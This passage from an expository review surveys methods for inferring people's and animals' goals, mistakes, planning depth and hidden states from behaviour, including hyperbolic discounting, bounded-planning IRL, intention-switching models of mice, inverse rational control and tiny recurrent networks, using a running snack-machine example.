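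*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats the smoking as a choice plus noise may predict it very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. The alternative is to model the smoker as a planner with structured error, so that the model specifies what goes wrong. Researchers usually choose the type of error in advance, though some try to learn it from data.

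### Temptation and mistaken beliefs

Evans and colleagues built planners with two kinds of structured error. The first is hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to immediate rewards and later reverse their plans. The model divides a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the discounting. If k = 1 and each step is one day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 after discounting. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the discounted values are $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

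The model distinguishes people who foresee this reversal from those who don't. In the study's main example, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café and passes a doughnut shop. Suppose that the café is worth 10 to her and a doughnut 6, that k is 1, and that the café is ten steps away and the shop eight. At the start, the discounted value of the café is 10/11, or 0.91, and that of the doughnut is 6/9, or 0.67, so she heads for the café. One step from the shop, the doughnut's discounted value is 3 and that of the café, now three steps away, is only 2.5, so she goes into the shop. Beth has the same preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

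The second kind of error is false belief. Someone may walk towards a noodle shop without knowing it is closed. This could also explain Beth's detour, as she may have hoped for noodles and settled for the café.

To work backwards from a route to its explanation, Evans and colleagues defined a large set of possible people, each with their own preferences, beliefs, discount strength, level of noise and degree of foresight. They calculated how probable the observed route would be for each person, then used Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each person was given the route. Alice, for example, would have gone to a branch of the doughnut shop closer to where she started if she had simply wanted a doughnut. The algorithm inferred that either her choices were very noisy or she hadn't foreseen the temptation. In the second case, she must prefer the café to the doughnut, or she wouldn't have set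 out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut when she passed the shop.

Experiments compared the method with human judgement. In one, 120 people rated explanations for these routes, knowing that the walker had accurate information. They gave the highest scores to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In another, 50 people saw a walker choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The algorithm put the probability that the walker preferred the café at 59 per cent, while a version that didn't model temptation favoured the doughnut shop. Of the 50 people, 54 per cent chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That result is consistent with an even split, so it gives little support to the algorithm's figure, but it does show that many people don't assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one. The walker was fictional, so nobody could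 check whether the algorithm or the people were right.

Reddy and colleagues studied people who misjudge the effects of their own actions. They had people play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. Their planner is Boltzmann-rational but uses the physics the player believes in rather than the game's actual physics. To infer those beliefs, they reversed the usual IRL problem by giving the algorithm the reward and finding the beliefs that made the player's actions most probable. A single task isn't enough for this, because every action could be explained by a belief that any action leads straight to the goal. They therefore used nine landing sites and assumed that the player's beliefs were the same for all of them.

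The 12 participants played as though they underestimated gravity, and they crashed often. The algorithm inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers used the inferred beliefs to help the players. For each key press, a program worked out what the player expected to happen and fired the thrusters that would bring it about in the real game. Players succeeded in landing significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

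The help also made the lander fly 30 per cent more slowly on average, which might benefit any player. The study compared the assistance only with no assistance, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from inferring the beliefs correctly. It also didn't recover an unknown objective from human play, because everyone knew the aim of the game. The researchers tested that step with simulated people moving around a grid. Ordinary IRL failed to find their rewards, but succeeded when given the beliefs learned from other tasks. Learning beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

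### Planning with limited effort

People may have accurate beliefs and still not think far enough ahead. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) combines this limitation with two others. Its simulated person plans only a few steps ahead, carries out that part of the plan and then plans again. The person can also temporarily confuse the goal, for example by spelling "paer" instead of "pear", and occasionally performs an unintended action, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

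A program infers a person's goal by running several hundred simulated people, each with a possible goal and possible errors. After each observed action, it gives more weight to the simulations that fit and drops those that don't. In one maze, a character collects gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The character uses a key on the first door to the red gem and can no longer open the second. Human observers and the program both infer that the character wants the red gem and has planned badly. The Boltzmann model, which assumes that the character has considered the whole maze, gives more probability to the yellow gem, because it is now the only one the character can reach without a key. Similarly, when the letters spell "paer", the Boltzmann model infers that the goal is "reap", which needs fewer moves than "pear".

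In two experiments of 16 scenes each, with 18 and 27 observers, the program's judgements correlated with the average human judgement at 0.87 and 0.86, higher than the Boltzmann model's in both. But the Boltzmann model did slightly better on the gem scenes where the character took only a few false steps, and did well in the spelling task when bad plans wasted only one or two moves. Noise therefore seems adequate for brief errors, while longer ones need an explanation. The researchers designed the scenes to contain the same types of mistake as their model, so the results don't show how common these mistakes are in ordinary life.

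In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) worked with records of human choices as well as simulations. They object that in the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action depends on its value but not on how hard that value is to work out. Someone who prefers an orange star to a blue one might go for the orange star when the way is obvious, but choose the blue one in a more confusing maze where the orange star is no further away. Boltzmann noise can't explain the switch, because the values haven't changed, but a limit on how far the person searches can.

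Their method gives each person a budget, the number of steps for which they run a planning procedure before acting. The procedure must be able to stop at any point and return its best answer so far. The researchers run it once up to the largest budget and record what it would have chosen after each step. They can then compare a person's choices with this record to estimate how long that person typically plans, and also the rewards if these are unknown.

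In simulated mazes, the method predicted 44 per cent of actions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for the Boltzmann model. The simulated people did have such budgets, so this shows only that the method works when its assumptions are true. With human data, the differences were small. In a game where one player describes a colour and another has to pick it out, the method scored 84.0 per cent against 83.9 when the researchers grouped players by skill, and 82.7 against 83.5 when they grouped rounds by difficulty. In chess, it predicted 44.17 per cent of moves, compared with 43.84 for the best rival planner and 42.06 for direct imitation, which involves no planning.

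The estimated budgets are more informative than these scores. They were larger for stronger chess players, for players facing stronger opponents and in games with more time per move, although the algorithm was given no information about how chess players think. This suggests that the budget measures something real about planning. But the researchers assumed that every chess player wanted to win, so the chess results don't show whether the method can recover unknown goals.

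### Foresight that changes with the situation

The way a person plans can also change within a few seconds. A pedestrian may think only of the next step while a car is close and look further ahead once the road is clear. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model that infers both a reward function and how far ahead people plan in each situation. Earlier studies had suggested that time pressure makes people plan fewer steps ahead and that the prospect of a large loss can make them stop exploring a line of thought.

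They start from adversarial IRL, which trains a policy and a discriminator against each other. The policy learns to act like the participants. The discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates whether the action came from a participant or the policy. Its estimates depend on a reward function, so as it gets better at recognising human actions, it learns which actions should get a high reward. The policy then trains on that reward, and the cycle repeats. The standard version assumes that people add up rewards over the entire future.

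The new model, SC-AIRL, has several policies that share one reward function but differ in their foresight. A policy with a depth of h adds up the rewards over the next h steps and relies on a rough learned estimate for everything after that. For pedestrians, the depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. For drivers, they were 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps, or between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds. Once these policies have finished training, a further component, the router, learns how to mix them. It assigns each depth a probability that depends on the current state, and the model's prediction is the weighted average of the policies:

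P(a | s) = Σ P(h | s) πₕ(a | s)

The inference relies on three assumptions: that people want the same things at every planning depth, that they count rewards explicitly only up to some limit, and that this limit depends on the visible situation. Kim and colleagues base these assumptions on experiments about human planning rather than inferring them from the data. They acknowledge that many combinations of reward and planning produce the same behaviour, the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

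They tested the model on two simulated road tasks. In the first, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross roads, with points for moving forward and finishing early and penalties for collisions. In the second, 47 people drove on a three-lane highway, scored more at higher speeds and tried to overtake every other car. The researchers held back 8 of the 40 road layouts and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios for testing. They compared SC-AIRL with standard adversarial IRL, a version that used one fixed depth, and a version that could change the mix of depths between episodes but not within them. They also compared it with plain imitation, which learns to predict the action from the state without inferring a reward.

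The table shows how often participants took each model's most probable action. It also shows the average gap between each participant's success rate and the model's when the model performed the task. Success meant reaching the end point on foot or overtaking every car on the highway.

| Model | Pedestrian actions predicted | Driver actions predicted | Gap in pedestrian success | Gap in driver success |
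|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 0.629 | 0.280 | 0.123 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 | 0.191 | 0.131 |
| Depths vary by episode | 0.617 | 0.675 | 0.188 | 0.128 |
| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | 0.718 | 0.178 | 0.119 |
| Plain imitation | 0.689 | 0.794 | 0.190 | 0.141 |

SC-AIRL was clearly the best of the models that infer a reward. The most useful comparison is with the version whose depths vary only by episode, because both have the same policies and number of parameters. Letting the depth change with the situation added 0.030 for pedestrians, about a third of the total improvement over standard adversarial IRL, and 0.043 for drivers, about half of it. For pedestrians, most of the rest came from giving the model a single limited depth. The standard model also stood still 15.5 percentage points less often than the participants did, and SC-AIRL reduced this difference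 to 4.9 points.

Plain imitation nevertheless predicted individual actions better than SC-AIRL in both tasks. This isn't surprising, because imitation trains directly on the actions, while SC-AIRL's policies can reproduce them only by pursuing the shared reward. On the highway, a simple rule based on the time before a collision scored 0.794, so predicting most of the drivers' actions doesn't require knowing what they want.

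The ranking changes when the models play whole episodes, because small errors can then accumulate and may lead a model into situations that its training data didn't cover. In both tasks, SC-AIRL's success rates were closer to the participants' than plain imitation's were. This advantage held in every training run on the highway, but in the pedestrian task it was slight and the two methods' ranges across runs overlapped. Imitation still matched the participants' overall frequency of each action at least as well as SC-AIRL did.

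The inferred rewards hardly depended on the new account of foresight. Kim and colleagues compared each participant's rewards from SC-AIRL and the standard model, and the correlation averaged about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Two training runs of the same model agreed only about as well. The improvement in prediction therefore came mainly from a better model of how people plan, not from different estimates of what they wanted.

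The rewards also differed from the behaviour in a way that makes sense, since a pedestrian who wants to cross still has to let cars pass. The researchers divided the crossing task into ten kinds of situation according to the zone of the road and the distance of the nearest car. The reward function gave a higher reward to moving up than to standing still in all ten, but participants stood still more often in six. Imitation learns that people stop in those six situations, whereas the reward function separates the stopping from the wish to cross.

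It is less certain whether the inferred depth measures foresight. People with higher anxiety scores varied their depth less, with a correlation of −0.30, but this weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for task performance. On the highway, more impulsive drivers increased their depth more when they came up behind another car, with a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment. But repeated training runs gave inconsistent estimates of how much each driver's depth changed. No one has yet checked the depths against an independent measure of planning. Kim and colleagues suggest doing so by putting participants under time pressure.

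The router's input is also limited to the state of the road, so it can't represent a driver who plans less carefully late at night, even if the traffic is the same as earlier. At the snack machine, where the world state never changes, it would produce the same mixture of policies every evening, whether the person was rested or tired.

### Why infer a reward at all?

Even if imitation is simpler and predicts actions better, one reason to infer a reward in Google Maps is that a reward function is smaller than a policy. A policy must specify which way to turn at every junction for every possible destination, so its size grows with the square of the number of road segments. A reward function needs only one set of values for the road network. Barnes and colleagues calculate these values once, store them and use a fast search to find the best route to any destination, including one that no traveller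 in the data had visited.

A reward function can also help someone do better than they did. A program that imitated the *Lunar Lander* players would crash as they did, but one that accounts for their aim and their misconception can land the craft. Jacob and colleagues similarly suggest that if we know someone in the maze wants the orange star but won't search far enough to find the way, a hint at the start may be all they need.

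The other main reason is to predict behaviour in new conditions, as in the study of Danish car taxes. Kim and colleagues didn't test this, because their held-back episodes had new layouts and traffic but the same rules, and imitation does well in those conditions. The evidence from Google Maps is mixed, because a reward function learned in one region was less accurate in others, even though the task was the same.

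Forecasts for the snack machine depend heavily on the assumed planner. If the owner raises the price of crisps, lowering their value to the person by 1 on the scale where β is 1, imitation still predicts fruit on 65 per cent of evenings, because all its data come from the old price. In the one-state model, the gap rises from 0.62 to 1.62 and the prediction rises to 83 per cent. In a two-state model, both gaps rise, which gives 96 per cent on rested evenings and 32 per cent on tired ones, or 75 per cent overall. But if a tired person grabs crisps out of habit without looking at the price, only the rested evenings change, and the overall figure is 69 per cent. The models behind the last two forecasts fit the original 300 evenings equally well and differ only in whether the tired person wants the crisps.

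## How can hidden internal states be recovered from behaviour?

The forecasts for rested and tired evenings relied on a table of probabilities, but an observer of the snack machine would have only a list of choices, such as fruit, fruit, crisps, fruit. The observer can't detect hidden states from the totals in that list, because a person with a single state could also take fruit on 65 per cent of evenings. The order of the snacks is more informative.

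### What the order of choices reveals

Suppose for now that the observer does know the table, and sees the person take crisps. The chance that the person was tired was 1/3 before the observer saw the snack. A tired person takes crisps with probability 0.85 and a rested one with probability 0.1, so Bayes' rule gives

P(tired | crisps) = (1/3 × 0.85) / (1/3 × 0.85 + 2/3 × 0.1) = 0.81

Tiredness tends to last, so this also changes the forecast for the next evening. The chance that the person will be rested is 0.19 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.4 = 0.48, and the chance of fruit is 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.52 × 0.15 = 0.51. If the person had taken fruit, the same steps would give a 0.73 chance of fruit the next evening.

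Statisticians call this filtering. The observer repeats it every evening, using the latest forecast in place of the original 1/3. A second bag of crisps in a row raises the probability that the person is tired to 0.90, and the chance of fruit the next evening falls to 0.48. That chance can never fall below 0.45, its value when the person is certainly tired tonight.

An observer who doesn't have the table can still count how often fruit follows crisps. Over 300 evenings, the person takes crisps about 105 times. If the evenings were independent, fruit would follow crisps about 68 times, but with the two hidden states it does so only about 53 times. Fruit is 22 percentage points more common after fruit than after crisps, whereas chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 6 points. So 300 evenings should be enough to show that successive choices are connected.

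A correlation between one evening's snack and the next isn't enough to show that a hidden state connects them. Someone with no moods might have a habit of repeating last night's snack, and choose fruit with probability 0.73 after fruit and 0.51 after crisps, just like someone with two hidden states. For the person with the habit, the chance of fruit after crisps is 0.51 whatever they ate before that. For the person with two hidden states, it is 0.48 if they also had crisps the evening before that and 0.53 if they had fruit. An observer would need thousands of evenings to detect this difference.

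### Fitting states that nobody sees

We could estimate the probabilities in the table by counting if we knew which evenings were tired ones, but we need those probabilities to work out which evenings were probably tired ones. The usual solution is expectation-maximisation (EM), which starts with a guess at the probabilities and alternates between the two calculations.

The expectation step calculates how probable each state was on each evening, using the evenings before and after it as well as the evening itself. For example, the probability that the person was tired when they took crisps rises from 0.81 to 0.90 if they take crisps again the next evening, and falls to 0.72 if they take fruit. The Baum–Welch algorithm does this efficiently by going through the record once forwards and once backwards.

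The maximisation step then counts an evening with a 0.81 probability of tiredness as 0.81 of a tired evening and 0.19 of a rested one. To estimate how often a tired person takes crisps, the algorithm adds up the tired fractions of the evenings with crisps and divides by the sum of the tired fractions of all evenings. It estimates the chances of moving between states in the same way. It repeats the expectation and maximisation steps with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

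Each round makes the observed record at least as probable as before, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is only better than similar ones, not the best overall. For example, if the first guess gives both states identical probabilities, no evening's record provides evidence for one state over the other, and the algorithm never separates them. Researchers can guard against this by starting from several different guesses. Even a successful run yields only two unnamed sets of numbers, and the observer has to supply labels such as "tired".

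### Goals that switch

In the snack model, each hidden state has its own probabilities of action. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) gave each hidden state, which they call an intention, its own reward function, so that the state represents what an animal currently wants. The animal moves between intentions with fixed probabilities, as the person moves between rested and tired, and makes Boltzmann-rational choices under each intention.

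Baum–Welch again gives the probability of each intention at each step. To find the rewards, the algorithm uses the probabilities of the actions to calculate the differences between their values, as with the fruit and crisps. Subtracting the part of each value that comes from future rewards leaves a set of linear equations for the immediate rewards.

Zhu and colleagues applied this to recordings of mice that had wandered for seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 positions, one of which had water. For ten water-deprived mice, a model with two intentions did best on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. Under the intention the researchers named "thirsty", the mice went directly to the water, and under the one named "tired", they returned to the entrance and stayed there. In a second group, which had not been deprived of water, the two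 intentions were "exploring" and "tired". The water-seeking intention appeared only in the water-deprived mice, which supports the label "thirsty".

An earlier method, dynamic IRL, lets the weights on several goals drift smoothly over time. The new method predicted the mice's behaviour better, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that intentions change in steps. But in a simulated test, the new method also did better when both methods had only one goal. They attributed this to its more exact way of solving for the reward, so part of its advantage may not come from switching between goals.

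Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* that discrete states impose artificial boundaries on behaviour. A mouse grooming its side may also be turning, and a model with one label per moment can't represent both. They instead describe behaviour as a blend of reusable components whose weights can change gradually. The same objection applies to the snack machine, since most people can be slightly tired.

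Fixed switching probabilities also depend only on the current state, so they can't represent someone who gives up after repeated failures. One remedy is to include recent positions in each state, but the number of states then grows quickly. In the labyrinth, tracking two positions instead of one increases it from 127 to 16,129.

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a recurrent neural network instead. The network updates a summary of the past with each observation and gives a probability for each intention. The algorithm multiplies each of these by the probability of the observed action under that intention, then scales the results to add up to 1. The resulting weights replace the Baum–Welch probabilities in the EM procedure. They determine how much each step contributes to each reward function and serve as training targets for the network.

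Sheng and colleagues first tested their model, PRISM, on a simulated traveller crossing a small grid. Each time the traveller met a barrier, a hidden frustration counter went up by one. The chance of switching between heading for the goal and giving up was 15 per cent times the counter, capped at 90 per cent. PRISM predicted the traveller's actions best, and in the example they show, the inferred intention changed sharply after repeated barriers. Its advantage in recovering what the traveller wanted was smaller. On a measure where lower is better, it scored 5.60 for the "give up" intention, compared with 6.12 for Zhu and colleagues' method, and this difference was not much larger than the variation between test runs. For the "goal" intention, the scores were 2.40 and 2.51, and a model with only one reward function scored better than both, at 2.06.

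In the labyrinth, PRISM with three intentions had an average log-likelihood of −0.65 per step on held-out data, compared with −0.73 for the best earlier method. It typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 0.52, rather than 0.48. Guessing among the four possible moves would give 0.25. However, the network uses the mouse's current move as well as its position to assign an intention, so the score seems to partly measure how well PRISM describes a move it has already been given, not only how well it predicts one.

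The number of intentions was a matter of judgement. The score kept improving as Sheng and colleagues added intentions, from −0.87 with one to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. They chose three because the maze had two obvious events, drinking and going home, which left exploration as the third, and because the gains were smaller after that. An earlier study had also used three, but Zhu and colleagues had settled on two for mice from the same experiment. In another of Zhu and colleagues' datasets, where nine mice chose between two water spouts, the information criterion was consistent with either two or three intentions, and they picked three because the result made more biological sense.

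Naming the states also takes judgement. Both studies found a state in which the mice headed for the entrance, which Zhu and colleagues called "tired" and Sheng and colleagues called "home". Neither study measured tiredness, and a mouse might also return to the entrance because it has drunk enough or feels safer there.

Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to recordings of people operating robot arms by remote control. When fitted with four intentions, it separated the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. These phases are easy to recognise, but they are probably not different goals. Someone who moves a cup across a table wants the cup on the other side throughout, so the fitted reward function can change while the person's goal stays the same.

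### Beliefs as hidden states

The models of the labyrinth assume that the mouse knows where it is and what its moves will do. But many decisions depend on things a person or animal can't see, and the important hidden state is then a belief about them. Reddy and colleagues inferred players' fixed misconceptions about the physics of a game. Inverse rational control also infers beliefs that change from moment to moment, along with the subject's rewards and costs. It treats the subject as solving a POMDP, updating its beliefs correctly and planning well, but with a partly false model of the world.

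Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, demonstrated the method on a simulated animal that collects food from two boxes. Food appears in each box and disappears from it at random. The colour of a box gives an unreliable indication of whether there is food inside, and the animal has to press a button to find out. Pressing costs 0.3 of a food reward and walking from one box to the other costs 0.4, while resting between them earns 0.2. The animal understands all this but has the wrong rates:

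| Chance per time step | In the simulated world | As the animal assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The effect of these errors is easy to calculate if we ignore the colours. Just after the animal empties box 1, it knows the box is empty. Three steps later, the chance that food has returned is 37 per cent, but the animal puts it at 44 per cent, so it is likely to come back too soon. An observer who assumed that the animal knew the true rates would have to explain the early return in some other way, for example by concluding that pressing the button takes very little effort.

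To infer the assumptions, the algorithm starts with a guess at the animal's rates and costs. It works out how an animal with those rates and costs would update its beliefs and choose actions, with a little Boltzmann noise in the choices. The expectation step then estimates what the animal believed at each moment from the colours it saw and the actions it took. The maximisation step adjusts the rates and costs to make the observed actions more probable, and the cycle repeats.

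After 5,000 time steps, the estimates were close to the animal's true parameters, and the inferred beliefs followed the real ones well. The inferred animal was somewhat too optimistic about finding food, but its penalty for pressing the button was also too high, and the two errors largely cancelled out. When Wu and colleagues simulated the inferred animal, it chose each action about as often as the original, spent similar amounts of time in each place and waited about as long between presses. Two animals with somewhat different beliefs and penalties can therefore be hard to tell apart with this method.

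*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to continuous movement. In its task, a firefly flashes briefly in a virtual landscape, and the animal must steer to where the firefly was and stop there. The landscape has no landmarks, so the animal has to estimate its position from the apparent motion of the ground. The observer can't see this estimate or the noise in the animal's senses.

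Working out the best policy separately for every possible set of assumptions would take too long, so Kwon and colleagues trained a single neural network that takes the assumptions as an input and acts well under any of them. The algorithm then searches for the assumptions under which the network's actions best match the animal's. Because the animal's perceptions are unknown, the algorithm averages over 50 simulated versions of them. The inferred assumptions closely matched the true ones.

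Both demonstrations used simulated animals that planned rationally from a mistaken model, so they show that the calculation works for such animals. Real animals and people may also plan badly or update their beliefs incorrectly, and inverse rational control would then have to explain those failures as false assumptions or unusual costs.

### Routines written as programs

Inverse rational control attributes a good deal of reasoning to its subject. Jha and colleagues think that people often follow routines without much thought, so their method, ROTE, instead describes behaviour as short programs.

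ROTE shows a language model a record of what someone did and asks it for many short Python programs that would produce the same behaviour. Each program returns one action for each situation. Real behaviour is less regular, so ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others. It then uses Bayes' rule to weight the programs by how well they fit the record, favouring shorter ones. It can replace programs that fit badly with new ones, and it forecasts behaviour by a weighted vote among the best.

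The weights quickly separate good programs from bad ones. Suppose there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1. A correct prediction then has probability 0.9 and an incorrect one has probability 0.02, so each mistake divides a program's weight by 45 relative to a correct prediction. After 20 actions, a program with one mistake outweighs an equally long program with five mistakes by about four million to one.

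Jha and colleagues wrote ten routines as finite-state machines, such as patrolling clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Ten people then acted out each routine from a description, without seeing the code. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of someone's play and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted the players more accurately than a network trained to imitate them, a method that inferred their goals and beliefs, and a language model that predicted the next action directly. It predicted the next action about as accurately as the human observers did. It was more accurate than they were on repetitive routines like moving in an L-shape, but less accurate on the clockwise patrol and the pink blocks.

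The programs ROTE generated from 20 steps of a scripted character's behaviour could also predict that character on a different map. These predictions were less accurate than those on the original map but more accurate than the other methods' predictions. ROTE's first prediction is slow because the language model has to write the programs, but later predictions only require running them.

The most relevant test for modelling people as automata compared different formats for the programs. The strictest format required the language model to describe the behaviour as a finite-state machine before writing any code. A looser one required it to define the states explicitly but left the rest of the program open. The strict format did as well as the others for characters that were state machines, but the looser format was better for the human players. A strict state machine wasn't the best description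 of what these players did, even though they were trying to follow routines that Jha and colleagues had designed as state machines. The strict format was also significantly worse than open-ended code in a household simulator where language models controlled the characters.

People's own routines may be less regular than the ones in the experiment, or more regular after years of repetition. We can't tell which from its results, because the players had only just learned what they were supposed to do.

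### Very small neural networks

The methods described so far require researchers to choose a form for the hidden states, such as intentions, beliefs or steps in a program. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) lets the data mostly determine that form. Its networks often have one to four units, each holding a number that changes after every trial, depending on the last action, its result and the current values of the units. These numbers determine the probability of each choice. The network has the same structure as an automaton, except that its state varies continuously and training determines the update rule.

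Ji-An and colleagues compared their networks with more than 30 established models of animal learning on similar tasks for monkeys, rats and mice. In one task, two monkeys completed 15,500 trials, each a choice between two options. One option gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. These probabilities swapped without warning, so the monkeys had to keep track of which option was currently better.

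A one-unit network has 40 or more adjustable parameters, while the established models have between two and ten, so a comparison on the training data would favour the network. Ji-An and colleagues therefore divided each animal's trials into ten parts. They used eight for training, one for choosing settings such as when to stop training, and one for the final test. They then repeated this with different parts. The networks predicted the animals' choices better than every established model in every dataset, though sometimes only by a small margin. Two units were enough in the simpler tasks and four in the most complicated one, and larger networks did no better.

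Modelling human behaviour required larger networks than modelling animal behaviour. Ji-An and colleagues used data from three experiments with 1,010, 918 and 1,961 participants, and networks with 5 to 20 units fitted best. Networks with two to four units still outperformed established models that tracked the same number of quantities. The human tasks had more options or more stages than the animal tasks, which may partly explain the difference in network size.

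Another difficulty with people is getting enough data. The networks needed between 500 and 3,000 trials from each subject before they outperformed the simpler models, and these participants had completed only 150 to 200. Someone who chose one snack each evening would take more than eight years to complete 3,000 trials. Ji-An and colleagues addressed this by training a large network on all the participants together, then training a small network for each person to reproduce the large one's probabilities. In one mouse task, this reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. The reduction depends on subjects being similar enough for one subject's choices to help predict another's.

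The networks are small enough to study directly. A one-unit network's internal state is a single number, the strength of the preference for one option over the other, so Ji-An and colleagues could plot how each result changed it. When a monkey's choice went unrewarded, its preference moved towards indifference, whereas an ideal reasoner who knew how the task worked would have counted the failure as evidence for the other option.

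In a two-unit network for the same task, the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the other option, rather than towards zero as established models assume. Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a standard learning model, which then outperformed the version with drift to zero and nearly matched the network. This is stronger evidence than the network's score alone, because one specific change to a simple model accounts for most of the network's advantage.

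### Different machines, identical behaviour

Even a model that fit the behaviour perfectly would not settle what the internal states are. Suppose the tired state at the snack machine is split into "weary" and "bored", each with the same action probabilities and the same chance of recovering. The resulting three-state automaton produces the same behaviour as the original. An observer could reject the three-state version as needlessly complicated, but other alternatives are harder to rule out.

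Suppose a person has no moods but has a running score that starts at 2/3, rises after fruit and falls after crisps. Each evening, they take fruit with probability 0.15 + 0.75 × the score. If the score changes in the same way as the observer's forecast of "rested" in the filtering calculation, it goes to 0.77 after fruit on the first evening or 0.48 after crisps. The chance of fruit on the second evening is then 0.73 or 0.51, as before. This person and the one who gets tired have the same chance of taking fruit after every possible sequence of snacks, so no number of evenings could distinguish them, although more evenings could eventually reveal the person who just repeats last night's snack.

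A one-unit network trained on the snack record could learn a score much like this one. The network might predict as well as the true two-state model, although nothing in it corresponds to being tired.

The two explanations predict different results if a colleague hands the person a piece of fruit one evening before they can choose. If the person's choices depend on a running score, and the gift has the same effect as fruit they chose themselves, the score goes up and the chance of fruit the next evening is 0.73. If their choices depend on tiredness, the gift is no evidence of how tired they are, and the chance is still 0.65. Repeating this on many evenings would distinguish the two explanations, which passive observation can't do.

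Ji-An and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in an artificial agent. Earlier researchers had concluded from the agent's tendency to repeat certain choices that it planned using a model of how its actions led to rewards, but other strategies can produce the same tendency. When Ji-An and colleagues plotted how each result changed the agent's preference, the pattern looked more like Bayesian inference about which option was currently better. The plots used more detail from the behaviour than the earlier summary, which helps only when the competing explanations differ somewhere in the data.

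### Checking the states against other evidence

The most common check is to test a model's predictions on held-out data. This catches models that have fitted chance patterns in the training data, but it can't distinguish the mood from the running score, and in the labyrinth example it would have led to choosing six intentions over three.

Parameter recovery tests a method by simulating subjects with known internal states and checking whether the method finds them. Ji-An and colleagues did this with several standard learning strategies, and the best network had as many changing quantities as the strategy that produced the data. Failures are especially informative, because a method that can't find a simulated subject's states is unlikely to find a real subject's.

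Evidence other than the choices themselves can better support the label given to a hidden state. For the snack machine, we could ask the person each evening how tired they are, or record how long they slept. If the inferred probability of tiredness tracked these measures, the label would have some support. Kim and colleagues similarly compared changes in inferred foresight with questionnaires on anxiety and impulsiveness, with mixed results.

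Researchers can look for an animal's inferred states in its brain. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) combined inverse rational control with a method for finding the inferred beliefs in neural activity. In Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, Xaq Pitkow, one of the researchers, reasons that if the modelled beliefs and their traces in the brain change in parallel, the model is probably capturing something real. Pitkow explains in a summary of the work that the demonstration used an artificial neural network trained on a foraging task. It therefore tested the method, but not whether animals have such beliefs.

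Brain recordings offer some evidence for internal states that differ from the state of the world. *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* reports recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that were free to decide when and where to look for food. The neural activity contained a compressed representation of task-relevant quantities, which predicted the monkeys' next choices better than the true values of those quantities did, as we would expect if the monkeys acted on their own estimates.

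*Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* inferred what each mouse expected before making a choice (its "subjective prior") and found signs of this prior throughout the brain, from early sensory areas to those that control movement. The prior depended on the mouse's previous actions, so it is closer to the running score than to a mood that comes and goes by itself. The researchers accept that others might call the same signal "motor preparation" in the movement areas or "attention" in the sensory ones, but they argue that the name matters less than the signal's properties, including how well it predicts the mouse's choices when the picture on the screen is too faint to help.

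## Can behaviour alone separate a person's mistakes from the person's goals?

Even if sleep records confirmed the two hidden states at the snack machine and we knew every probability in the table, we still couldn't tell whether the crisps the person takes when tired are a lapse or what they want.

Some uncertainty about goals would remain even if people never made mistakes. That part is easier to understand, and also easier to reduce.

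### Ambiguity without mistakes

Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. This is harmless because the order of preferences also stays the same. Their second example, a reward function that gives everything the same value, is a bigger problem because it makes every policy optimal and therefore fits any behaviour.

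Reward shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. In an invented example, a person spends each year either inland or on the coast, and a reward next year counts for 0.9 of the same reward this year. Here are two possible reward functions:

| Where the year begins | Where the person spends it | Reward if they like the coast | Reward if they like coming back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inland | Inland | 0 | 0 |
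| Inland | Coast | 1 | −8 |
| Coast | Coast | 1 | 2 |
| Coast | Inland | 0 | 10 |

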